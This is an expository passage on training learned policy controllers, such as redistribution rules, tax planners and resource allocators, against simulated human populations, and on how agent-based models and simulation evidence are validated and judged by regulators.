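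The team then added the new data to the old and repeated the process. In a longer preprint, Koster and colleagues report 10,000 training updates with 1,024 simulated games each. That is about ten million games, far too many to play with people.

The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. It won a majority against every rival.

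| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

The learned rule's narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule came from games with equal or moderately unequal endowments. In the most unequal games, it got 47% of the vote, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

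The human referees were 61 former players who practised on virtual players for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They responded less than the learned rule did to how much people contributed. The players did not know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred the human if they had known.

### Imitated players and rational ones

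The rival rule, trained on simulated rational players, provides the best evidence about simulators. The team replaced the simulated players that imitated people with ones that adjusted their contributions to increase their own payoff, and otherwise trained the rule in the same way. In unequal games, the resulting rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played under it, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off, including the poorer players it was meant to please.

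The simulated people's behaviour therefore changed which rule the optimiser produced, and real people liked the resulting rule less. This happened only when players started with different amounts. When they started with equal amounts, the two learned rules were about equally popular, with 71 of 148 votes going to the one trained on imitated players, so a self-interested player was a good enough model of a person in that setting.

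According to the preprint, imitation also has a weakness, because a rule in training may make payouts that nobody in the recorded games received, and the virtual players then have to extrapolate. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, describes the difficulty as circular, because developers need good models of people to find a good rule but need people living under that rule to build the models.

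A later project got around this circularity by alternating between collecting data and improving the rule. It began with a random redistribution rule, recorded how people played and voted, trained virtual players on the records, and used them to find a slightly better rule for the next group. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. This is the repeated retraining of performative prediction, with new volunteers supplying the data each time. A city using this method would have to put its residents through about seven successive rules.

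### A pool that can run dry

In Democratic AI, the way the rule divides the fund in one round affects the size of the next round's fund only through the players' reactions. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gave the controller a longer-term problem. A pool holds at most 200 units. Each round, the controller hands out some or all of them to four players, who decide how much to return. What they return grows by 40%, and the game ends if the pool is empty. If the controller hands out all 200 units, the players must return 71% to refill the pool, leaving 57 units a round to keep between them.

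The simplest rules give each player

w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · (the player's last return / all players' last returns)

where R is the size of the pool. With w = 1 everyone gets the same, and free riders quickly empty the pool. With w = 0, players receive in proportion to what they returned. A player who returns nothing then receives nothing in the next round, has nothing to return, and is out for good.

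The researchers again trained a controller on virtual players that imitated people, then tested it on 40 groups and each of three simple rules on 40 more. Only 5% of groups reached round 40 under the equal rule. The proportional rule raised that to 60%, but none of those groups still had all four players taking part. The learned controller raised it to 65%, and a little over half of those groups still had all four. Players under the learned controller also kept about two and a half times as much in total as those under the proportional rule, and the money was shared more equally. When players returned too little, the controller usually cut them off for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

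The virtual players predicted these outcomes well, including how much they varied from group to group. For a harder test, the researchers wrote a simple rule that mimics the learned controller by setting w = (R/200)²². With a full pool, everyone gets an equal share. At 190 units, about a third of the pool is shared equally and the rest in proportion to returns, and at 150 units almost all of it is shared in proportion to returns. No data from this rule was used to build the virtual players, yet they correctly predicted that it would do about as well as the learned controller. The stability premise therefore held for a new rule within this game.

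The simulation's forecast held for the 40 rounds that the experiment tested. Simulated games lasted 271 rounds on average under the learned controller and 105 under the proportional rule, so the experiment covered only the beginning of the forecast. In a further experiment, 80 groups each played three games in a row, about 80 rounds in all. Players' earnings rose from the first game to the third under a retrained version of the controller and fell under the proportional rule. This is encouraging because the players didn't find ways to exploit the controller even when they had more time to look for them.

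Players preferred the simple rule to the retrained controller, even though they earned slightly more under the controller. They called the simple rule fairer and easier to understand. However, the instructions explained how the simple rule worked, while players under the controller read only that it was meant to make them as much money as possible. Players may have preferred the simple rule because it was explained to them rather than because it was simple. A fairer comparison would have described the controller's behavior in equal detail, for example that it cuts people off briefly and then lets them back in.

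### Workers who learn to avoid tax

Imitation requires records of how real people behave, and a government considering an untried tax has none for that tax. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) instead used simulated workers trained by reinforcement learning. Each simulation has four or ten workers, who gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. Each worker learns to earn as much as possible after tax for as little work as possible. A planner, also trained by reinforcement learning, sets the tax rate for each income bracket and divides the revenue equally among the workers.

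The workers adapt in ways nobody programmed. Some specialise in building and others in gathering, and some shift income from one year to another to lower their tax. In the four-worker economy, the planner improved the balance between equality and total income by 12% compared with the Saez formula, a standard way to derive tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people respond to tax. A measure of welfare that gives more weight to low earners rose by 8%.

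Zheng and colleagues' method only partly avoids the Lucas critique. They state that it does not suffer from the critique because the workers adapt to each new tax, but the designers still chose what the workers want, how much they dislike working and what they can do. For instance, the workers can delay income but cannot hide it, so the planner never has to deal with tax evasion.

For a 2020 preprint, the team also tested a learned tax schedule on paid participants recruited online. In the preprint's simulations, the schedule improved the balance between equality and income by 16% over standard schedules. With real people, this main advantage disappeared, and the balance was only about as good as under the Saez formula. The learned schedule still did better than the formula on the measure that favours low earners.

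An agent that adapts optimally may not adapt as people do. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that people rely on rules of thumb, mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and react to how a choice is described. They also tend to think only a step or two ahead about what others will do. People may also adapt more slowly, because a taxpayer sees one tax year at a time, whereas the simulated workers settle on their behaviour after a huge number of practice years. If a government revised its rates every year, taxpayers might never settle into the behaviour seen in the simulation.

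Zheng and colleagues defend the assumption of rational workers by arguing that taxes involve high stakes and recur every year, so people have the motive and the practice to respond well. If so, real taxpayers may be closer to the simulated workers than volunteers in an online game are. The failed transfer is therefore a reason to doubt the 16%, but it doesn't prove that the learned schedule would do no better in a real economy. The team says that conclusions from this simulated economy are not meant for real-world use.

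### Populations played by language models

A language model can simulate a person without recorded games or a reward. The developer describes someone in a prompt, such as a nurse with two children and a long commute, and asks what that person would do. *TaxAgent* (2025) has a language model set taxes in a simulated economy, where it outperformed the Saez formula. Like the AI Economist's 12% gain, this improvement has been shown only in simulation.

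Because the method is simple, its errors are easy to miss. Luo, Arora and Guirado warn in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) that language models tend to stereotype parts of the population. They cite research by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson on how models "flatten" identity groups, making their members too much alike.

A simulated population can match the real average and still produce a bad forecast if it varies too little. Suppose 1,000 drivers value a trip into town at anything from €0 to €4, spread evenly, while the values for their simulated counterparts are spread evenly between €1.80 and €2.20. Both populations average €2, and a €2 charge deters half of each, so a trial at that price would reveal no difference. Now suppose the town wants to deter only a quarter of the drivers. A €1.90 charge does this in the simulation, but it would deter 475 of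 the real drivers, almost twice as many as intended, when €1 would have been enough.

The prompt is another source of error. A simulated driver may answer differently when asked about "a new charge" than when asked about "a way to cut congestion". Real people are sensitive to wording too, but they hear about a measure from newspapers, neighbours and road signs, not from one sentence written by the modeller. Developers can at least rerun the simulation with several wordings. If the best measure changes with the wording, the result depends on the prompt rather than the population.

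Larooij and Törnberg's 2025 review of these simulations is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) observe that developers usually judge such systems by whether the behaviour is coherent and plausible. That is a weak test for a language model, which has learned from human writing to produce plausible text. The researchers tested the virtual players in the pool game more strictly, by comparing the predictions with what new groups of people did under a new rule.

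### Rehearsing a graduation ceremony

Li and colleagues worked with a university's emergency team for about 16 months to build a language-model simulation of the university's graduation ceremony. In the final version, 13,000 agents moved through the crowd and passed on information during various emergencies. The emergency team had previously planned such events by adapting the last year's arrangements and discussing what to improve. It knew of older crowd models but had not used them, because it doubted they captured enough local detail.

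The officials did not initially promise to act on the results. They became interested once the researchers simulated things that the officials could check against reality. Early versions with obvious mistakes were useful because they prompted the officials to explain how people's roles and relationships worked in practice. The simulation later influenced volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, although it did not forecast what would happen in an emergency.

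This is good evidence that officials can find such a simulation useful, but not that its agents would behave like a real crowd in danger. A researcher can compare the simulation with a count of how people leave an ordinary ceremony. People who hear a gunshot may behave quite differently, and nobody can arrange an experiment to find out. The officials' trust therefore rested on ordinary behaviour, which they could check, but their plans were for an emergency. That may be acceptable for adding a volunteer at a confusing exit, which does little harm if the simulation is wrong, but it would be a poor basis for locking one of the exits.

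### Conditions for using simulated populations

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for letting such simulations inform important public decisions:

- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Past records of these groups partly reflect discrimination, so a model that reproduces the records may present the discrimination as a finding. Developers should also check the model against what members of the group report, and state which behaviour it cannot capture.
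- Developers should not simulate a population without its participation. The people affected should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about behaviour, and should have a formal opportunity to dispute the results.
- Someone must be accountable. The public record should name who commissioned the simulation and who made each important choice, and the body that commissioned it should not control its validation.

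They also worry that accurate simulations could be misused. A model that helps officials evacuate a crowd could help an attacker cause the most harm, and a model of how immigrants respond to support services could help a hostile government plan deportations.

The best argument for using simulations more widely is that officials have to decide anyway. Without one, the emergency team would have relied on last year's plan and its own judgement, which contain assumptions about behaviour that nobody has written down or tested. A rough simulation can expose those assumptions with little effort, and demanding full public participation first might mean that a small team never builds one. Anthis and colleagues argued for optimism in their 2025 paper, *LLM social simulations are a promising research method*.

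This argument is convincing when a simulation suggests ideas that people then examine on other grounds. It is much weaker when a decision depends on a number that only the simulation supplies, such as the share of residents who would obey an order. In that case, the accountability precondition seems to be the minimum requirement, and it is also the easiest of the three to meet.

Luo and colleagues go too far in proposing that any divergence between a model and a community's own reports count as a failure of the model. People know things about their lives that a modeller does not, but they can be wrong about how much they have changed, as Stockholm's drivers were.

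### From a game to a town

The players in these experiments were strangers recruited online in Britain and the United States. Those in the 2022 study earned at most £8 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes. They could not talk to one another, form a political party, hire an accountant or move to another game with a better rule. When someone dropped out of the pool game, the researchers discarded that group's data, which affected about 10% of games. Discarding the data is sensible in an experiment on cooperation, but leaving is one of the main ways people adapt to a toll or a tax.

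A town also has connections that a group of four lacks. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) treats as an open question whether a learned allocation rule can sustain cooperation when people exchange resources only with their neighbours, in overlapping groups of different sizes. Behaviour in larger populations can also shift abruptly, which Tacchetti and colleagues illustrate with the telephone, which few people wanted until enough others had one. Virtual players that imitate behaviour from before such a shift would not predict it.

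The games are more informative when a rule fails than when it succeeds. If a tax schedule loses its advantage among volunteers with a few pounds at stake, its designers need a specific reason to expect it to do better in a town. The same goes for the rule trained on rational players, since a wealthy resident has more ways to withdraw than a player with ten coins. A success mainly justifies a larger and longer trial.

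Even if a rule transferred perfectly, a town would face a risk that doesn't show up in averages, because it has only one pool. When the researchers ran the pool game with 40 groups, the learned controller did best overall, but the pool still ran dry before round 40 in 35% of the groups.

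## How agent-based models are validated

In the pool game, researchers could recruit new players, give them a new rule and compare their behaviour with the forecast. Most people who model a city or an epidemic cannot do that, so they have to judge their models on weaker evidence. They also use several terms that are easy to mix up.

- *Verification* checks that the program does what its authors intended. It should catch a sign error that makes simulated drivers prefer the slower road.
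- *Calibration* fits the model's parameters to observed data.
- *Validation* tests whether the model is accurate enough for a stated use.
- *Accreditation* is an organisation's formal decision to accept a model for a particular purpose.

Calibration is often mistaken for validation. The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* (2026) treats any adjustment meant to bring a model closer to the data as calibration. If a team finds that its traffic model matches a set of road counts poorly, changes some settings and then reports a good match with the same counts, it has only calibrated the model. To validate the model, the team would need counts it had not used before.

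Troost, Huber and colleagues (2022) go further in *How to keep it adequate*, arguing that validation cannot be one step at the end of a project. They define validation as substantiating the premises behind a conclusion drawn from the simulation. A good match with data therefore helps only if it supports a premise the conclusion needs.

### Five kinds of test

The two-road town, where new signals speed up road A, shows how far each kind of test can go.

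| Test | In the two-road town | What a pass leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible rules | People who know the town find the simulated drivers believable | How strongly drivers react |
| Fit to aggregate data | The model puts 750 cars on A and 250 on B | Whether other rules would fit as well |
| Fit to several patterns at once | The model also matches travel times and their change on wet days | Behaviour that the recorded conditions never brought out |
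| Prediction of unseen data | The model predicts next month's counts | Whether behaviour changes with the signals |
| Prediction of an intervention's effect | The model predicts the counts after the new signals | Whether the next intervention is similar enough |

Modellers usually test plausibility by asking experts. In a stricter version, proposed by Lee Schruben in 1980, experts receive shuffled real and simulated reports and try to tell them apart. Both versions depend on the experts, who may know the subject well but have little experience of social simulation.

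Plausibility is a weak test, but it can catch errors that a comparison with data would not. The model that fixed each road's share of drivers matches the old counts perfectly and would keep predicting them as long as the signals stayed the same. But it is implausible, because any commuter knows that people switch to a faster road.

Matching several patterns at once is a harder test for a model than matching a total, because a wrong rule that gets the total right by luck will probably get another pattern wrong. This test is standard in ecology. *How to Relate Models to Reality?* (Graebner, 2018) distinguishes a model's ability to reproduce observed patterns from its ability to represent the mechanism behind them. Testing against more patterns makes it harder for a model with the wrong mechanism to pass, but not impossible.

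Holding back some of the data protects against overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of one sample. Troost and colleagues recommend also comparing the model with a simple alternative, such as an average or a continued trend. Many American COVID-19 models did worse over several weeks than one such alternative, a forecast of no change. But held-back data usually come from the same period as the rest, when people were living under the old rules.

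Only the last test directly checks the stability premise, because it is the only one in which people have had a reason to react. Stockholm's model passed a test of this kind when the city introduced its charge. The virtual players in the pool game also passed one when the researchers tried a rule that was absent from the training data. Each pass covers only one intervention, so Stockholm's result is good evidence about another cordon charge with a fixed schedule but much weaker evidence about a price that changes every five minutes.

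### The GEH statistic

Traffic engineers have an unusually precise standard for fit to aggregate data. For each road they compare the modelled hourly flow M with the counted flow C:

GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

If the model puts 1,100 cars on a road where traffic counters recorded 1,000, the GEH statistic is √(20,000/2,100), or about 3.1. The usual limit is 5, so this road passes.

The statistic allows larger percentage errors on quiet roads. A modelled flow of 150 against a count of 100 is 50% too high but passes with a score of 4.5, while a modelled flow of 4,500 against a count of 4,000 is only 12.5% too high but fails with a score of 7.7. This suits planning, because 50 extra cars on a side street matter less than 500 on a motorway.

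The Department for Transport's current guidelines, dated May 2026, set these targets:

| What the engineers compare | Acceptable difference | Share that should meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flow on a single road or turn | GEH below 5 | More than 85% |
| The same flow, by an alternative measure | 100 vehicles an hour for flows under 700, 15% for flows from 700 to 2,700, and 400 vehicles above that | More than 85% |
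| Total flow across a line of several roads | 5% | About 95% |
| Journey time along a route | 15%, or one minute if that is more | More than 85% |

A model can meet the first target while almost one road in seven is wrong by any amount, and those errors could be at the junction that a new controller will run. The department therefore asks engineers to explain the outliers and look most closely at the area around a proposed scheme.

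It also warns against distorting a model to meet the targets. Engineers can improve the fit by *matrix estimation*, which alters the table of trips between places until the modelled flows agree with the counts, but the altered trips may no longer resemble the ones people make. If a model can meet the targets only through large changes to the trips, the department wants the engineers to leave the trips unchanged and report a worse fit.

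None of these comparisons involves a change in how the road works. In the two-road town, assuming that everyone travels within one hour, the model with fixed shares has a GEH of 0 on both roads before the new signals. After the drivers on B switch to A, the model still predicts 750 cars on A and 250 on B, but the actual counts are 1,000 and 0. Its GEH rises to 8.5 on A and 22 on B.

The limit is also wide compared with the improvement a controller might achieve. On a road that carries 1,000 cars an hour, a model can overestimate the flow by 160 cars an hour and still pass, while a controller that improves flow by 3% adds 30 cars an hour. Part of the error may cancel when engineers compare runs of the model with and without the controller, as it did in Gothenburg, but the GEH does not test for this.

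The Department for Transport gives similar general advice. It says that meeting the guidelines is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be fit for its purpose. It judges a model by whether the outputs support robust conclusions, and recommends varying the weaker parts of the model to see whether the case for a scheme still holds. In the department's experience, models of this standard have been robust enough for appraising major schemes, though that experience mostly concerns changes much larger than 3%.

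### When two rules fit the same data

Troost and colleagues call two candidate models *equifinal* if the available data are not enough to tell them apart. This invented epidemic shows why equifinality matters for a controller.

Agent-based models with different rules for human behaviour can fit the same data equally well. For example, a government might order people to reduce their contacts whenever deaths in an epidemic exceed five per million per day, and lift the order when deaths fall below five. Over three waves, contacts drop to 60% of normal during each order and return to normal afterwards. One modeller concludes that people are afraid and has them cut contacts by 40% whenever deaths exceed five, while another concludes that people are obedient and has them make the same cut whenever an order is in force. Both models reproduce every day of all three waves because the orders were in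 force exactly when deaths exceeded five.

The government then hands the decision to a controller that issues orders earlier, while deaths are still at one per million. With normal contacts, each infected person infects 1.5 others. If people obey orders, the early order lowers this number to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. If they act only out of fear, the order has no effect. Starting from 1,000 infections, the fourth round of transmission produces about 660 new infections if people obey and 5,060 if they act only out of fear.

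Mixtures of the two rules fit the data just as well. Let s be the share of the old 40-point drop that was due to fear. Under an early order, the reproduction number is

R = 1.5 × (0.6 + 0.4s)

which is below 1 only if s is less than one sixth. The three waves are compatible with every value of s from 0 to 1, so they say nothing about whether the controller will work.

A fourth wave under the old rule would not help either. Troost and colleagues call this problem a lack of *structural identifiability*. They distinguish it from a lack of *practical identifiability*, in which the data contain some difference between the candidates but too little to measure reliably. If the government had once issued its order two days late, the records would include two days on which the rules give different results, but ordinary variation in contacts might hide the difference.

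To solve the structural problem, researchers need observations from a wider range of situations, or observations of a different quantity in the same situations. Goolsbee and Syverson got a wider range by comparing neighbouring American counties that had different orders at the same time. They attributed only 7 points of a 60-point fall in shop visits to the orders. If orders accounted for the same share of the fall in contacts in the invented country, s would be 0.88 and R would be 1.43, so the early order would fail.

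A controller that always follows its threshold can make its own data less informative, because it produces no days when deaths are high and no order is in force. A hesitant government produces some, and they help separate what people do out of fear from what they do out of obedience.

When developers cannot get better data, they can run the controller against every behavioral rule that fits the data they have. If the controller does well under all of these rules, developers do not need to know which one is right.

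### A protocol in twelve steps

The protocol that Troost and colleagues propose follows this kind of reasoning through a whole project.

- In steps 1 to 3, modellers define the question, decide how accurate the answer has to be, and list what they know about the system and what data they can get.
- In steps 4 to 6, they compare the situations in the data with those the question is about, break the model into components, and choose candidate rules for each.
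- In steps 7 to 9, they write down the remaining uncertainty, including alternatives they will not test, check whether the data can separate the candidates, and choose a statistical method to do so.
- In steps 10 to 12, they carry the uncertainty through the simulations and judge whether the conclusion survives it.

Step 4 is difficult for a new controller because the data describe people without it, while the question is how people behave with it. Troost and colleagues say modellers in such cases cannot assume the accuracy they measured will carry over. They have to rely on knowledge of how the system works, and the data can at best help them choose between explanations.

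Step 5 partly helps, because researchers may be able to test a component even when they cannot test the whole model. For example, nobody has observed how a particular group of farmers will cope with a warmer climate, but researchers can test a model of crop growth in regions that are already warmer. Similarly, a traffic team can test how simulated drivers brake and accelerate, even if it has no data on how many people will change their route.

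Step 6 applies the Lucas critique. Modellers should hold a parameter fixed only if the new measure will not change it. If people's reactions change, either the model has to generate that change or the modellers have to vary it from outside the model.

The protocol sets no passing standard. Troost and colleagues think no single procedure would work for all agent-based models, because the models serve such different purposes. A careless team could answer every question badly, but a reviewer could see its answers.

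### What modellers document and what they test

A reviewer also needs to know what is in the model. The most common format for describing it is the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts and Details). The overview states the model's purpose, the kinds of agents and their properties, the scales of time and space, and the order in which things happen. The design concepts include how agents adapt, what they can sense and which processes are random. The details cover the starting conditions, the input data and each submodel, ideally precisely enough for someone else to rebuild the program.

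An ODD description shows what a model assumes. If the submodels section says "75% of drivers take road A", for example, a reader can see why the forecast ignores drivers switching roads. The description doesn't test the model, though, and even a wrong model can be described very well. Another format, TRACE, records how the modellers tested and analysed the model.

Most modellers use neither. *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?* (Von Hoene, Von Hoene and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 536 agent-based modelling studies of COVID-19.

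| Practice | Studies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated the model's assumptions | 491 | 92% |
| Quantified uncertainty | 407 | 76% |
| Shared the code | 219 | 41% |
| Involved stakeholders such as officials | 73 | 14% |
| Used a standard format such as ODD | 36 | 7% |
| Described a comprehensive validation framework | 12 | 2% |

More than half of the studies explored interventions, the kind of question that is hardest to validate, and only nine made real-time forecasts. Studies that claimed to be relevant to policy reported some form of evaluation more often than the rest (80% against 69%) but were less likely to share their code. The reviewers agreed on only 74% of their entries before resolving differences, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a more generous reading is very unlikely to raise the count from 12 studies to a majority.

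Models built with officials do somewhat better. *The Transparency Imperative* (Belfrage, Lorig and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 publications about such projects, of which 32 reported some validation. Only three of those also documented the model and gave the officials a written report of the results. The 32 include projects whose only test was to ask people whether the model looked right. No project combined another form of validation with a standard description and public code.

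### Who accepts the model

*[In]Credible Models* (Belfrage, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) studies the next step, in which a public body decides whether to rely on a model. It defines credibility as a measure of confidence in the conclusions a model can support. Officials may trust a bad model, which is the *model user's risk*, or reject a good one, which is the *model builder's risk*.

The user's risk can be severe. *[In]Credible Models* describes a fishery model that overestimated how fast North Atlantic cod reproduce, which led to overfishing and the near-collapse of the stock. Von Hoene and colleagues give an example from Britain in 2001, when a model of foot-and-mouth disease forecast a much larger outbreak than occurred and prompted the culling of millions of animals. The second case is less clear because the cull may have made the outbreak smaller, so comparing the forecast with the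 outcome cannot show whether the model was wrong.

An earlier literature review by members of the same team covered policy projects since 2000 and found no mention of a public administration formally assessing a model's quality before using it. Some assessments may have gone unpublished, but the gap is striking because researchers in this field often say their work will support decisions.

Military organisations have more experience. Under rules from 2006, the US Coast Guard first decides whether a simulation suits the problem. It then specifies the intended use and the acceptance criteria, and appoints an accreditor, who plans the assessment. The final decision document sets out how staff may use the model, and approval can be partial. If later modifications exceed set thresholds, the process starts again. This rule would matter a great deal for a learned controller, since each round of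 retraining produces a new policy.

*[In]Credible Models* adapts this process to social simulations, with an accreditation unit that is independent of both the modellers and the officials. In the paper's imagined example, a city is deciding whether to close its schools in an epidemic. The unit, made up of an epidemiologist, a sociologist and a specialist in agent-based models, requires a full list of behavioural assumptions before the results come in. The simulation then suggests that lonely children may meet elsewhere and cancel out the benefit of closing schools. The behavioural scientist who warned the University of Illinois about rule-breakers would have had a formal say in a unit like this. The researchers have not yet tried the process on a real decision.

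The US National Academies have a broader framework, developed for a committee that reviewed an agent-based model of smoking for the Food and Drug Administration. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessing the Use of Agent-Based Models for Tobacco Regulation* (2015) divides an evaluation into five parts:

- resources, such as money, data and experts on smoking;
- activities, from the first concept to programming, testing and communication;
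- outputs, including design documents and a record of the model's limitations;
- outcomes, meaning what regulators, researchers and tobacco companies later do differently;
- the environment in which the project takes place.

It also provides a standard set of questions for describing a model, including whether the social ties between agents can change, whether the simulated measures are realistic, and whether the modellers used data to set the agents' rules, to validate the results, or both. From the answers, a reader could quickly identify a model that has evidence for how people smoke now but none for how they respond to regulation.

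The committee was especially concerned about the early design stage. It cites a 2007 National Research Council report, which found that review panels often accept a model's key assumptions without discussion and spend their time on the programming and the application. Yet the framework judges a whole project, including whether the results were worth the cost, so a model could be inexpensive, well explained and popular with regulators and still be wrong about how smokers will react.

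### Testing the controller as well as the model

A controller needs further tests, because it can fail in a model that is accurate enough for other purposes. The most common is *sensitivity analysis*, in which modellers vary the inputs and see how much the result changes. Garrone (2025), in *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design*, mentions two standard methods. Morris screening changes one input at a time from many starting points, which is a cheap way to find the inputs that matter. (The CovidSim study also had to cut its list of 940 inputs before the main runs.) Sobol indices then measure how much of the variation in the result Y comes from an input c:

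S = Var(E[Y | c]) / Var(Y)

Suppose a managed-charging scheme saves €100,000c a year, where c is compliance, the share of owners who leave it switched on, and costs €20,000k, where k is an uncertain factor. The developers think c lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and k between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Compliance then accounts for 80% of the variance in the net benefit and the cost factor for 20%. If the developers are more confident and put c between 0.65 and 0.75, the shares reverse, although the scheme is the same. If they fix c at 1, compliance accounts for none of the variance.

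A sensitivity analysis can therefore make compliance look unimportant because the modellers assumed too narrow a range for it. According to Von Hoene and colleagues, the influential COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation assumed uniform compliance with distancing and produced inaccurate estimates with narrow uncertainty bands. A break-even value is harder to distort. In the earlier calculation for the Illinois campus, testing stopped working once about one infected person in ten ignored a positive result. Officials don't have to agree on a range for compliance before asking whether that many students might break the rules.

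Garrone proposes comparing four versions of a simulation, in which people either follow fixed rules or learn, and the controller either stays the same or keeps changing. The difference in performance between the versions with fixed rules and those with learning shows how much of the controller's success depends on nobody reacting. In the two-road town, the saving fell from 5,625 minutes to zero as drivers gained more ways to react. The version in which both people and controller change is the closest to a controller that its developers regularly retrain. That version may never reach a steady state, so Garrone measures average performance over a final stretch of time.

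Developers can also run an *adversarial search*, in which they freeze the controller and train the simulated people to profit from it or make it fail. In the earlier example of a peak-time rebate, the simulated people would soon learn to use one extra kilowatt-hour on each of the three baseline days, which costs 45 cents and earns 65. That would suggest lengthening the baseline to ten days, which would raise the cost to $1.50 and make the trick unprofitable.

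The search covers only actions the developers have put into the model. Simulated customers who can vary their electricity use would discover the stadium's trick of switching on the lights before a test, but they would not discover that an engineer can bypass a sensor.

Another test estimates how much the training itself inflates the controller's score. A developer who compares many policies on a limited number of simulated runs will tend to pick one that was lucky. If Ĵ(θ) is the average score of policy θ on those runs and J(θ) its average over all runs the simulator could produce, then

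E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ)

Suppose ten policies are each worth 100, and their measured scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the ten will score 107.7 on average, and the best of a hundred such policies will score 112.5. This excess over the true value is called *optimisation bias*. The developer can reveal it by running the winner again on fresh simulations, where its average falls back to 100. The roboticist Fabio Muratore and colleagues use a more refined estimate, which compares a policy with others trained on separate sets of simulations, to decide when a robot has trained enough.

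This estimate removes the effect of luck, but not of mistakes that every run shares. Fresh runs of the two-road model with fixed shares would show the same saving of 5,625 minutes every time, because they all contain the same error. To find that error, the developers need to test with a simulator that has different rules, or with real drivers.

### Can anyone validate a social model?

Sanstad reports in *Assessing Agent-Based Models for Regulatory Applications* that some energy modellers regard validation as fundamentally inapplicable to their work. They project energy use decades ahead, and it is unclear whether a good fit to past data provides any assurance about 2040. They defend their models as internally consistent, plausible and a source of insight. A related argument in the literature on agent-based models is that social theory can often support, at best, predictions of general patterns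 rather than detailed outcomes.

Sanstad accepts the difficulty but criticises how modellers deal with it. They often take a parameter from studies that used a quite different kind of model, choose the middle of the range where estimates vary, and then run a handful of scenarios. The evidence may support every other value in the range equally well, so this approach conceals much of the uncertainty.

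The usual reply is that validity depends on the use. A model can rank two measures correctly even if it gets the effect of both wrong, as long as the errors affect them equally. The objection is also weaker when forecasts can be checked quickly. The operator of a traffic signal can compare a forecast with the actual traffic the next morning, while an energy modeller has to wait decades for an outcome. The objection remains strong for slow changes, such as shifts in where people choose to live.

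Saying that a model provides insight does little to justify relying on it for a learned controller. A minister who reads an energy scenario can treat its numbers with caution, but an optimiser chooses whatever scores highest by those numbers. If nobody can validate them for the controller's purpose, its developers may still use the simulation to generate candidate controllers, but they need other evidence to justify deploying one.

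Troost and colleagues show that even an unrealistic model can support a firm conclusion. In their example, simulated farmers foresee the effects of climate change perfectly, make the best possible decisions and help every neighbour in need. If these farmers still go hungry, real ones will probably do no better, and the case for government help is strong. But if the simulated farmers do well, we can't conclude anything about how real ones would do.

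The same reasoning works in reverse for a controller tested with an adversarial search. If a rebate scheme still saves power when every simulated customer exploits it as fully as possible, real customers are unlikely to prevent it from saving power, provided the model includes every trick available to them. If the scheme fails the test, it might still work in practice, because real customers may not notice the loophole or may not think 20 cents is worth the trouble.

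## What regulators ask of simulation evidence

Few modellers follow the scholarly protocols for agent-based models, and nobody requires them to. Companies that use simulations to win approval for a driverless car or a heart implant have to satisfy a regulator, and so do power grid planners. These regulators have had to decide how good a simulation must be, so their rules are a natural starting point for regulating learned controllers. But they wrote these rules mainly for models of machines, bodies and electrical equipment, and it is less clear which errors the rules would catch in a simulation when the public adapts to the controller.

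### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

A manufacturer needs *type-approval* before it can sell a new kind of vehicle in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the system that drives a fully automated vehicle. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which means no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

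Regulators allow simulation as evidence, especially for situations that are hard to stage on a track or a road. But it may not be the only evidence, and it cannot replace the physical tests that the approval authority must run or witness. In these tests, for example, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h, a dummy cyclist crosses at 15 km/h, and other cars cut in at various distances and speeds.

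The manufacturer also has to justify its *virtual toolchain*, the linked programs that simulate the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings. It does so in a "simulation handbook", which must cover:

- what the simulation is for, which assumptions it makes and where it stops being reliable;
- the data behind the model, and how the team calibrated it;
- the training and experience of the people who validate and use it;
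- checks for programming errors and numerical errors;
- a sensitivity analysis that identifies the most important inputs;
- the comparison with physical tests, and the uncertainty that remains.

The manufacturer must also store every version of the toolchain used for the approval evidence, so that an auditor can trace a result to the version that produced it.

In outline, the manufacturer compares the simulator with physical tests by first choosing scenarios and measurements, such as the car's speed over time or the moment it starts to brake. It sets a threshold for acceptable agreement and explains why it is good enough for the purpose. It then compares the simulated and physical results, estimates the remaining uncertainty and adds a safety margin. Suppose that on the track the car stops an average of 0.5 metres closer to the dummy than the simulator predicted, and never more than 0.8 metres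 closer. With a margin of 0.8 metres, a simulated run in which the car stops 0.6 metres short of a pedestrian counts as a failure.

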